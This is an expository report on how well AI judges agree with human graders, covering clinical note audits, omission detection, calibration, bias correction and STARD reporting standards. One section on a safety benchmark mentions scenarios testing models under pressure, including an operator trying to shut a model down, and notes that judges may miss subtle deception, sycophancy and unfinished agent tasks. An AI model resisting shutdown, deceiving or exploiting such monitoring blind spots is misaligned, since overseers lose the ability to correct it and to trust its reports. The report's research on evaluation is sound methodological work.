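Correlation with human grades is weak evidence that an AI judge can reliably approve or block answers. Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and Yitzhaki tested AI grading of a paediatric chatbot called PANDA on 51 queries and concluded that the AI grading "correlates reasonably" with doctors' grading. A hospital that wanted to block unsafe answers would still need to know how many unsafe answers the judge let through.

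The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which a judge reviewed a list of possible errors. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An agreement rate measured with one set of instructions may be a poor guide to the same model's agreement with humans under another.

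In the paediatric evaluation, panels of different AI judges agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

### Errors that leave nothing to read

A validation set can contain many errors but few of the kind most common in practice. Across three audits of AI scribes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can find omissions.

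The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a clean note with a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact established by the consultation transcript, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They then tested eight judge designs that differed in three ways: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

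The main measure was the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight designs scored 79–94% on added or altered content and 50–63% on removed facts. The best design, which looked for missing information and combined eight scores, reached 94% on added or altered content and 63% on removed facts.

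In practice, a judge has no clean copy of the note for comparison. When judging single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other designs flagged 40–42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Most of these failures occur because the task is hard for these judges, not because the cases are ambiguous or rare. The researchers knew which facts were missing because they had removed them, and omissions are common in real notes. When a scribe invents a finding, the judge can look for it in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and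 it raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes.

People may not find these omissions unusually hard to catch. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether the error was an omission or a false statement. The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing test cases by how difficult doctors find them would not reveal this weakness in a judge.

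A developer who tested the best design only on added and altered content would report a score of 94%. If omissions made up 54–86% of errors, as in the three audits, the same judge would score about 68–77%. MEDEC, an existing set of clinical texts with errors that physicians labelled, contains no omissions, and the same design scored 83% on a sample of it.

Even a test made up entirely of omissions can favour the easy ones. Clinical notes often repeat themselves, and about half of the critical facts that a scribe might get wrong appeared more than once in the clean notes. The best design picked out the flawed note in 69% of pairs when the researchers had removed every trace of the fact, but in only 53% when a full restatement survived elsewhere. Removing every trace also proved difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the researchers' checks, often because the fact was still there. (Some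 of the cases with a surviving restatement are arguably ambiguous, since a careful reader could still find the fact.)

The best design scored 68% when the missing fact was critical and 57% when it was peripheral, so its overall result slightly understates how well it handles the most important omissions. Even 68% is poor, though, because guessing would score 50%.

The figures depend on the judge. Fox and colleagues mainly used a model from the GPT family and did not let it reason before answering, to match the budgets they consider typical in practice. A model from the Gemini family scored up to 68% on omissions, and one of its two designs caught about 20% of the affected single notes with few false alarms. The gap between omissions and other errors remained. The benchmark is stricter than good medical practice, because a doctor may reasonably leave a minor fact out of a note.

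Researchers commonly score an AI-written note by comparing it with a clinician's note from the same consultation. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such clinician notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A study that used these notes as its reference could mark a judge wrong for noticing a real omission, or right for missing one.

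### When the experts apply different standards

Clinicians can usually check the transcript to see whether a note kept a particular instruction, but they may have no similar check for whether a problem is worth mentioning. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, which usually means a kappa below about 0.4. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the reference.

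A hospital using the auditor would also receive the disputed flags, so it would need more than an accuracy figure for the undisputed flags. The audit is better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because the urologists disagreed about problems the auditor had already flagged.

An AI judge and a clinician can notice the same fault and disagree about how bad it is. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, the judge gave four cases the lowest score for safety, factual consistency or both. Its reasons included missing dosing and monitoring details and recommendations that departed from guidelines. In two of the four cases, rheumatologists gave the same reasons but a higher score. They combined the guidelines with their own experience and newer evidence. The judge followed the guidelines more strictly, so if it was wrong, it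 was too cautious.

An AI judge can disagree with experts even when the experts agree with each other. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* compared a judge with rheumatologists on several aspects of chatbot conversations. The judge's agreement with the rheumatologists was weak on the difficulty of the question and moderate on whether the answer was ready for a patient to read. The rheumatologists agreed closely with each other on both, but the judge gave the highest rating much less often than they did. The mismatch therefore came mainly from the judge, and removing the items the experts disagreed on would not have eliminated it.

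An AI judge's verdict can also match the clinicians' partly by luck. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of answers written for patients, in which AI judges were close to chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they rarely identified the same omission. These cases still count as agreement, although a chatbot revised on the judge's advice would still lack what the clinicians wanted.

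### Clinical tasks on which judges do well

Some AI judges of clinical answers perform well on realistic cases with serious consequences. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used 1,285 exchanges in which 112 patients from two Mayo Clinic sites asked an AI assistant about their procedures. Physicians sorted each exchange into one of four categories, and the judge chose the same category 93.1% of the time (kappa of 0.85).

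Agreement was at least 84.9% within each of the four categories, so it did not come only from easy, correct answers. In a simpler analysis of whether each answer was correct, sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity was 90.2%. If a correct answer counts as the positive result, the judge rejected about nine in ten incorrect answers, and the published figures imply that about 28% of the answers, or roughly 350, were incorrect. Rejecting most of that many incorrect answers is much stronger evidence that the judge can catch errors than a high agreement rate on a set with only a handful of them.

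*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* reports 96.5% agreement between an AI judge and one physician on the accuracy of 200 diagnoses. Most of the seven disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should match "pneumonia". In an emergency department either verdict could be reasonable, because a provisional diagnosis may be enough to start treatment. Excluding these disagreements would have raised agreement by at most 3.5 points.

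The rheumatology judge also agreed substantially with physicians on safety, but did badly on question difficulty. The radiology judge was mostly too strict, marking as ambiguous 102 answers that the panel accepted as accurate. High stakes alone evidently don't make a case hard to judge. The judges did best when checking a specific statement or diagnosis, and worst when they had to notice an omission or decide how serious a fault was.

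### Fifty transcripts behind a safety benchmark

Safety researchers test how AI models behave when honesty or obedience has a downside. For example, a simulated user might pressure a model to endorse a bad business plan, or an operator might try to shut the model down before it finishes its task. An AI judge then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. Anthropic's tool Petri automatically probes models for worrying behaviour, and its tool Bloom generates tests of a behaviour the researcher specifies.

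Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used Petri and Bloom to help write a benchmark of 904 scenarios, which they ran on 24 models. They wrote their own instructions for the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, so their validation doesn't apply to the judges built into those tools. The judge scored each transcript from 1 (the exact failure the scenario was testing for) to 5 (exemplary), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

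To validate the judge, Petrova and Burden chose 50 transcripts based on the scores it had given them. Twelve had a score of 5, eight had a score of 1 or 2, and the other 30, which they called borderline, had a score of 3 or 4. Five people rated each transcript on the same scale. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's average scores was 0.84, and the two scores were within one point for 84% of the transcripts. When the researchers sorted the scores into pass (4 or 5), borderline (3) and fail (1 or 2), the judge and people agreed on 70% of the transcripts.

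Petrova and Burden didn't filter out the difficult cases, since 30 of their 50 transcripts were borderline. If most transcripts in the full benchmark are clearer than these, the 70% understates the judge's agreement with people. The correlation, however, probably overstates it, because the clear passes and failures widen the range of scores. If 3s were as common as 4s, 1s were as common as 2s, and the judge's typical error was the same throughout, the correlation within the borderline group would be only about 0.55.

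Petrova and Burden report how much the human raters varied in each category, but they don't report the judge's agreement with people separately for middling scores. The overall figure limits how high that agreement could be. The judge matched people on 70% of 50 transcripts, or 35. If it matched them on all 20 of the clear transcripts, it matched them on only 15 of the 30 borderline ones. For agreement on the borderline group to be much higher than half, the judge would have to disagree with people on several of the transcripts it considered clear.

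The middle of the scale matters because the cutoff for passing falls between 3 and 4. Random errors around that cutoff will largely average out over 904 scenarios, but a judge that consistently gave a 4 where people would give a 3 would raise every model's pass rate.

The human ratings provide some evidence that flagrant failures are easy to recognise. The standard deviation of people's scores was 0.33 points for failures, 0.67 for passes and 1.01 for borderline cases. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because scores near 1 have less room to vary than scores near 3. Still, people seem to agree that a model has failed when it plainly lies or helps with a dangerous request, and a study that left out such cases would make judges look worse than they are.

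The validation sample could reveal little about subtle failures, however. A judge that overlooks a deception will give the transcript a high score, and only 12 of the 50 transcripts had the top score. Even if people had found nothing wrong with any of the 12, the true share of failures among top-scored transcripts could still have been as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Petrova and Burden warn that judges may share blind spots for subtle misbehaviour. Judges of computer-use agents do err on the lenient side, often accepting unfinished tasks as successes.

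Petrova and Burden also checked whether the judge and people had the same reasons for their scores. Each scenario listed good and bad behaviours to look for. The judge's choices matched those of most raters fairly well on the good behaviours (an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match), but the F1 score on the bad behaviours was only 0.11. If the judge and people had marked equally many bad behaviours, only about one mark in nine would have matched. The sample had just eight clear failures, so that figure could change a good deal in a larger study. But as with the incomplete medical answers, it suggests that a judge can reach the same verdict as people without identifying the same problem. The judge's explanations would then be a poor guide for a developer deciding what to fix.

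### Choosing test cases by the judge's own scores

Like Petrova and Burden, Contreras (2026) used AI judges' scores to choose which cases people would rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Contreras gave 25 models 20 everyday prompts five times each, producing 2,500 responses. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer.

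People rated 300 of the responses, which Contreras drew from every model family and from the lower, middle and upper thirds of the judges' scores. Contreras warns that this deliberately widened range raises the agreement figures. The first two columns of figures below show correlations between the 25 models' average scores from people and from judges. The last column measures agreement on single responses, where 1 is perfect agreement.

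| Trait | Judges' scores for the same 300 responses | Judges' scores for all 2,500 responses | Agreement on single responses (the 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The two columns use the same human ratings of 300 responses but average the judges' scores over different sets of responses. The drop from 0.78 to 0.63 for guardedness, a model's tendency to refuse or be cautious, is therefore not the size of the inflation. In the first column, the judges' averages cover the same responses that people rated, about 12 per model. If one model happened to give several unusually cautious replies, the human and judge averages would rise together. In the second, the judges' averages cover 100 responses per model, most of which no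 person rated, so chance differences between the two sets lower the correlation.

The drop therefore has at least two causes, and for three of the five traits it is 0.03 or less. The range of scores may not have widened much. If each third of the scores contained about the same number of responses, drawing equally from the three would roughly reproduce the original spread, unless ties or the balancing by model family changed it. A cleaner test would keep the 300 pairs of scores and weight each response by how common its kind is among all 2,500. The difference between the weighted and unweighted figures would measure the effect of the selection.

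As with translation metrics, success at comparing whole models is weak evidence of success at judging single outputs. Boldness has a correlation of 0.57 across models but an agreement of only 0.16 on single responses. Deference, the tendency to do as the user says and withhold judgment, has low figures in every column. It is related to sycophancy, a common subject of safety evaluations. People agreed poorly with one another about deference (0.20 on the same kind of measure), and so did the judges (0.31), which suggests that the raters disagreed about what counts as deferring.

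Spreading a sample across the scores tends to raise a correlation, but it can move an agreement rate in either direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* had two audiologists rescore 50 of the 804 evaluations by its judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of the judge's A, B, C and D grades, whatever their shares in the full set. Suppose that a judge gives these grades to 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of answers, and that experts agree with 95% of its As, 60% of its Bs and Cs, and 90% of its Ds. Agreement would be 76% in a balanced sample and 85% across all the answers. (These shares and rates are invented, and the study describes its audit as a calibration check, not a definitive validation.)

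The danger is greater for sensitivity. Suppose that a safety judge passes 900 of 1,000 transcripts and fails the other 100. People check 50 from each group and find that the judge was right about 45 in each. The sample contains 50 real failures, and the judge caught 45 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%. But the 50 passed transcripts represent 900. If the error rate in each group matches the sample, the judge missed 90 real failures and caught 90, so its true sensitivity is 50%. The agreement rate is 90% in both the balanced sample and the full set, so it doesn't reveal the difference.

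## Abstaining and correcting: two methods that depend on the human-labelled sample

A developer can account for an AI judge's mistakes by letting it abstain when it is unsure, or by letting it score everything and then correcting the overall result for its typical errors. Both methods need a calibration sample, a set of outputs that people have labelled. The developer uses the labels to decide how confident the judge must be before its verdicts are reliable enough to use (for abstention), or to estimate how often it passes bad outputs and fails good ones (for correction). A sample of easy cases makes the judge look more reliable than it is, so both methods give misleading results.

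### Answering only when confident

An abstaining judge needs a measure of its own confidence. *Trust or Escalate* found that the probability GPT-4-turbo assigned to its verdict was a poor measure. On one set of chatbot answers, it differed from the actual rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average, mostly because the model was overconfident. The paper's alternative is to have the judge imitate several people. The judge sees a few examples of human preferences and gives a verdict, then repeats this with other examples, using up to five sets in total. The confidence score is the average of the resulting probabilities, which is low when the simulated people disagree. This method cut the average error to about 10 points.

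The researchers then set a threshold using about 500 human-labelled comparisons. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate how low the true agreement rate could plausibly be, and they stop before this limit falls below the target. Suppose that 300 of the 500 comparisons clear a threshold and the judge agrees with people on 270 of them. The observed agreement is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as about 87% (the lower limit at 90% confidence). The threshold is therefore acceptable for a target of 85% but not 90%.

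The procedure gives this guarantee, which holds for at least 90% of the calibration samples a developer might draw:

P(judge agrees with people, given that it answers) ≥ target

When the researchers left out the safety margin and chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4's observed agreement reached 85%, its agreement on new comparisons met that target in only 54% of 1,000 trials. Even with the margin, the guarantee covers only the average over all answered comparisons, so agreement could be much lower on one kind of request.

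To save money, the system starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, and escalates to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when the previous judge's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena comparisons, the system answered 63.2% of them and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. GPT-4 agreed with people on 78.5% when it judged every comparison. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90%, the system answered 55.7%. Neither dataset had a "tie" label, so the 63.2% and 55.7% are shares of the comparisons in which people named a winner.

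If GPT-4 would also have reached 85.8% on the comparisons the system answered, its agreement on the rest must have been about 66%. Abstaining identifies the comparisons that someone else should decide, but it doesn't improve GPT-4's verdicts on them. It is a defensible form of filtering if the developer reports how many comparisons the system abstained on and who decided them. Otherwise, the 85.8% is no more informative than an MT-Bench figure that omits the judge's inconsistent votes.

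The unanswered comparisons were harder for people too. When three to five people judged each one, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% for the answered comparisons. If people chose at random, the majority in panels of this size would still average 69–75%. Many of the unanswered comparisons were therefore probably close to ambiguous, though not all.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration sample has the same mix of cases as the comparisons in use. When the researchers calibrated the system on some chatbots and tested it on others, it still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but they didn't test a shift to harder cases. A good confidence score would limit the drop in agreement on harder cases by making the judge abstain more often, which would lower coverage. But suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of the clear comparisons it answers and 75% of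 the ambiguous ones. If ambiguous comparisons rise from 10% of those answered during calibration to 80% in use, agreement falls from 88.5% to 78%, below an 85% target.

### Consistency as a substitute for confidence

A cheaper substitute for a confidence score is to trust only the verdicts that hold in both answer orders. *JudgeProfile* applied this filter to AI judges that compared responses on 87 attributes, such as verbosity and factual accuracy. When two judges' overall choices both matched the reference label, the filter raised their agreement on attributes from 79% to 92%. When both chose the response that the reference label rejected, it raised their agreement nearly as high, from 76% to 91%, at 27% coverage.

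High agreement between consistent judges is therefore almost useless for telling whether their overall choices match the reference. The attribute judgments may still be correct in both groups. For example, two judges can correctly judge that one response is more detailed but give detail more weight than people do.

The filter also changes how much each attribute counts towards average agreement. On average, two judges both gave consistent verdicts on 56% of the verbosity comparisons, 25% of those on factual accuracy and only 10% of those on internal consistency. (Some responses don't differ in accuracy or consistency.) Verbosity, on which filtered agreement was 97%, therefore counts more than twice as much as factual accuracy, on which it was 85%.

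Counting the missing verdicts can reverse a conclusion about which comparisons produce more agreement. After filtering, the judges agreed on 91% of attribute comparisons but only 77% of overall choices. When "no consistent verdict" was treated as a third possible answer, the average kappa was 0.43 for attributes and 0.49 for overall choices.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Abstention suits decisions about single outputs. A developer who only wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are good can have the judge score all of them and then correct the resulting share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

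Let θ be the true share of good answers, q1 the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and q0 its specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). The judge's pass rate *p* includes the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose that 70% of the answers are good and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in use. The judge passes 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62% of the answers. With the right sensitivity and specificity, the correction recovers the true share of good answers, (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 70%.

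Now suppose the developer calibrated the judge on clear cases, where its sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. The corrected estimate is (0.62 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 63%, which removes hardly any of the error. A larger sample of clear cases wouldn't help. With 500 good and 500 bad answers in the calibration sample and a very large test set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 65% and exclude the true value.

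The result can be worse if the sample is misleading about only one kind of error:

| Sensitivity in the sample | Specificity in the sample | Corrected estimate (truth 70%, raw score 62%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 63% |
| 95% | 80% | 56% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% |

In the third row, the developer would have done better to leave the raw score alone.

The formula allows the calibration sample to contain a different share of good answers from the test data. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied the calibration sample's share from 25% to 75% while half of the test answers were good, and the estimate stayed unbiased. But the formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The spectrum effect violates this assumption, because both figures fall when more cases are borderline. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error rates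 may also vary with the length, style or type of the responses.

They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. In each trial they picked a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration, so the calibration set and the remaining comparisons had the same mix of easy and hard cases. The test shows that the method works when its assumption holds.

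Even then, correction may not be worthwhile. The confidence intervals for the win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before its corrected estimate can be more precise than the average of the human labels. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

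### Error rates that do not carry over

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's.

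Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, and the judge's raw score for it was 69.9%. Correcting that score with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers gave an estimate of 24.4%. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind and the corrected scores 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

Fiedler derives the error from using the wrong rates. If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity differ from the values in the calibration sample by Δq1 and Δq0, then:

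error = (θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator uses the sample's values. It is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a given mismatch distorts the estimate more when the judge is weaker. For Mistral Large, the denominator was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's own answers, and a correction based on Gemma's answers had a confidence interval from 0% to 100%.

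In this case, the error rates changed with the model that wrote the answers. A change in difficulty would have the same effect, and a developer could miss either change. On mathematics questions, the judge's overall reliability didn't differ detectably between the two models, but the correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points even though the two were practically level.

### Judges that accept almost everything

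AI judges often make one kind of error much more than another. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still agree with the experts on most items. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts 91% of the time on such a set, slightly less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting everything.

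Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected caught 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

With a judge this lenient, an easy calibration sample can push the correction in the wrong direction. The judge in the example passes 94.4% of the feedback, although only 92.5% is valid. Suppose the invalid items in the calibration sample are blatant, so the judge catches half of them. The corrected estimate is then (0.944 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.46 = 97%, which is further from the true 92.5% than the raw score of 94.4%.

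Jain and colleagues had more success with a correction that estimates every judge's error rates and every model's share of valid feedback together. Given expert labels for five of the models, it predicted the share for a sixth to within 1.2 points, whereas a single judge was off by up to 17.6 points. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which they call a strong assumption. It may have held well enough here because all the models commented on the same student programs, but the biology results show that it can fail even when the questions are identical.

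### Choosing which outputs people label

The simplest protection is to choose the outputs for labelling at random from those the judge will score. The sample then has the same mix of easy and hard cases, apart from chance differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that requires this random sampling. It uses prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form takes the judge's average score over all the outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) in the labelled sample.

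In the earlier example, people would pass 70% of a random sample and the judge would pass 62%. Adding this 8-point gap to the judge's overall pass rate of 62% gives 70%. In a sample of clear cases with the same share of good answers, the judge would pass 68%, so the developer would add only 2 points and report 64%.

A small random sample can be enough to expose a serious bias. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses simulated data, a student tests whether a new prompt improves the written feedback from an interview-practice tool. The AI judge gives higher scores to longer feedback, and the new prompt produces shorter feedback, so the raw scores show no difference. With 15 randomly chosen outputs labelled for each prompt, the corrected result puts the new prompt 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale, close to the true gain of 1.5. Despite its bias, the judge's agreement with the human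 labels is high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In the wider simulations, too, scores needed correction even when agreement was high. With a kappa of 0.81, tests on uncorrected pass/fail scores wrongly found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

Arawjo also simulated samples in which an item's score affected its chance of being labelled, as can happen when a developer mostly asks people to check outputs with extreme scores. The corrected tests performed worse on these samples because their guarantee depends on random selection. Tests that compare two systems on the same items were least affected by mild departures from random selection, probably because some of the distortion affects both systems equally and cancels out. Arawjo advises researchers who can't sample at random to use these paired tests and disclose the problem.

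When failures are rare, a random sample contains few of them, which makes the judge's specificity hard to estimate. A sample of 200 pieces of feedback from Jain and colleagues' data would contain about 15 invalid ones. If the judge caught four of those, its true specificity could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. For the lenient judge described above, the corrected share of valid feedback could then be anywhere from about 60% to 97%.

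Developers can get more information from the same number of labels by oversampling the hard cases and then reweighting the results. They first divide all the outputs into strata using something they know before anyone labels them, such as the judge's confidence, whether its verdict changes with the order, or how many judges in a panel object. They then label a random sample from each stratum, with extra labels for the hard ones, and weight each stratum by its share of all outputs:

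overall agreement = Σ (stratum's share of all outputs × agreement in its sample)

Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 outputs are routine, with 95% agreement, and 2,000 are hard, with 60% agreement. The developer can afford 400 labels:

| Labels (routine, hard) | Agreement, unweighted | Agreement, reweighted | Margin of error, hard outputs | Margin of error, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320, 80 | 88% | 88% | ±11 points | ±3 points |
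| 200, 200 | 77.5% | 88% | ±7 points | ±3 points |

In this example, oversampling makes the result for hard outputs more precise without making the overall figure less precise. Without reweighting, the judge would appear 10 points worse than it is. Sensitivity and specificity also need reweighting. In the safety example with 900 passed and 100 failed transcripts, each labelled pass should count as 18 transcripts and each labelled failure as two, which gives the true sensitivity of 50%.

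Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the judge's pass rate separately in each stratum and then combining the results. Suppose the judge with 80% sensitivity and specificity overall scores 95% on both measures for the clear half of the answers and 65% for the hard half, and that 70% of the answers in each half are good. It passes 68% of the clear half and 56% of the hard half, and correcting each with its own rates gives 70% for both. If the hard share later rises to 80%, the overall pass rate falls to 58.4%. Correcting that with the old 80% figures would give an estimate of 64%, while the separate corrections would still give 70%.

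This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same within each stratum, so the strata have to capture whatever makes cases hard for that judge. Hard strata also need many labels, because at 65% accuracy the formula's denominator is 0.30, which more than triples any error in the measured pass rate.

If a developer deletes disputed items from the human-labelled sample, weighting the remaining items cannot make up for the loss. Keeping the disputed items causes a different problem, because the correction assumes that each output has one true label. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. For ambiguous outputs, the corrected pass rate therefore estimates how often that rule would produce a pass.

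## Reporting standards from medicine applied to AI judges

Readers can't allow for missing cases unless a study reports that cases are missing. Medical journals used to publish studies of diagnostic tests that often left out how researchers had recruited patients or how many they had dropped from the analysis. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors drew up the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), a minimum list of facts that every such study should report. They chose facts that would help readers judge whether a study's design had biased its result and whether the result would hold for other patients.

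### What STARD requires

The original list had 25 items and appeared in two dozen journals. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised the list and expanded it to 30 items.

The items follow the order of a research paper. The title or abstract should identify the work as a study of diagnostic accuracy, and the introduction should state what the test is for. In the methods, researchers should describe how they found patients, ran the test and established the true diagnosis, including whether the people interpreting the test knew the diagnosis, or the reverse. In the results, they should show who took part, how the test compared with the diagnosis and how precise the accuracy figures are. The remaining items cover limitations, implications for practice, registration, the study protocol and funding.

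The items below do most to expose selection. The last column gives an equivalent for studies of AI judges.

| STARD 2015 items | What medical researchers report | Equivalent for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3) | What the test is for and its place among other tests | Whether the judge will rank models, label training data or approve single outputs |
| Eligibility and recruitment (6–8) | Who could take part, and how, where and when the researchers found them | Which systems and prompts produced the outputs, and which outputs the researchers ruled out |
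| Sampling (9) | Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether the outputs are a random sample of those the judge will score |
| Indeterminate and missing results (15, 16) | How the researchers handled them | Treatment of ties, reversed verdicts and unusable replies |
| Participant flow (19) | A diagram of how many patients remained at each stage | The number of outputs left after each exclusion |
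| Severity and alternative diagnoses (21) | How ill the patients were, and what the people without the disease had instead | The shares of clear, borderline and disputed items |
| Cross-tabulation (23) | Test results against true diagnoses | Every combination of the judge's and people's verdicts |

The item on intended use was new in 2015. A medical test can replace an existing test, add to it, or serve as triage by selecting patients who need further tests. An AI judge can have the same roles. A false alarm takes only a few minutes of a person's time if the judge is just selecting chatbot replies for that person to read, but if the judge replaces the person, nobody corrects its false alarms or the problems it misses.

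If the first CEA study had followed the item on alternative diagnoses, readers would have known whether any of the people without bowel cancer had inflamed bowels. On sampling, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that doctors see equivocal cases as well as textbook ones, and that selecting consecutive cases helps to include both.

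The cross-tabulation is probably the most useful of these items. Readers can use it to calculate the agreement rate, kappa, sensitivity and specificity, then recalculate them under a different rule for borderline results.

### What STARD-AI added

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the list to AI systems that diagnose disease. More than 240 people from different countries took part in the consensus process. The guideline has 18 new or modified items, which cover the data, the AI system, how researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against particular groups.

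Several additions in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concern selection. Researchers must list their exclusion criteria in the order they applied them, separately for patients and for data. If they recruit 1,000 patients and then discard 150 blurred images, they must report the second step separately instead of folding it into a general description of who was eligible. Research on AI models involves many such exclusions of data. For example, McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with middling stakes scores.

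Researchers must also report whether the condition is distributed in their data as expected among the people the test is for, and how any outside test set differs from the development data. Other items cover who labelled the data and what experience they had, any analysis of the system's errors, and whether its outputs remain available for audit.

STARD-AI doesn't cover AI judges, and disease severity has no exact counterpart in a chatbot conversation. For hard items, the nearest equivalent may be how close two answers are in quality, or whether the judge can answer the question itself. For ambiguous items, it is how much competent raters disagree. A study of a judge needs to report both difficulty and ambiguity, because the items people disagree on are often not the ones that are hard for the judge.

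### Counting inconclusive test results

Many medical tests sometimes give a result that is neither positive nor negative. *15. Indeterminate results*, guidance from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes complete reporting of health research, cites rates of up to 40%.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish two kinds of inconclusive result. An invalid result comes from a test that failed, for example because the urine sample was contaminated, and repeating the test may fix it. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but didn't settle the question, for example because the blood reading fell in a range found in both healthy and ill people. Repeating that test will probably give another inconclusive result.

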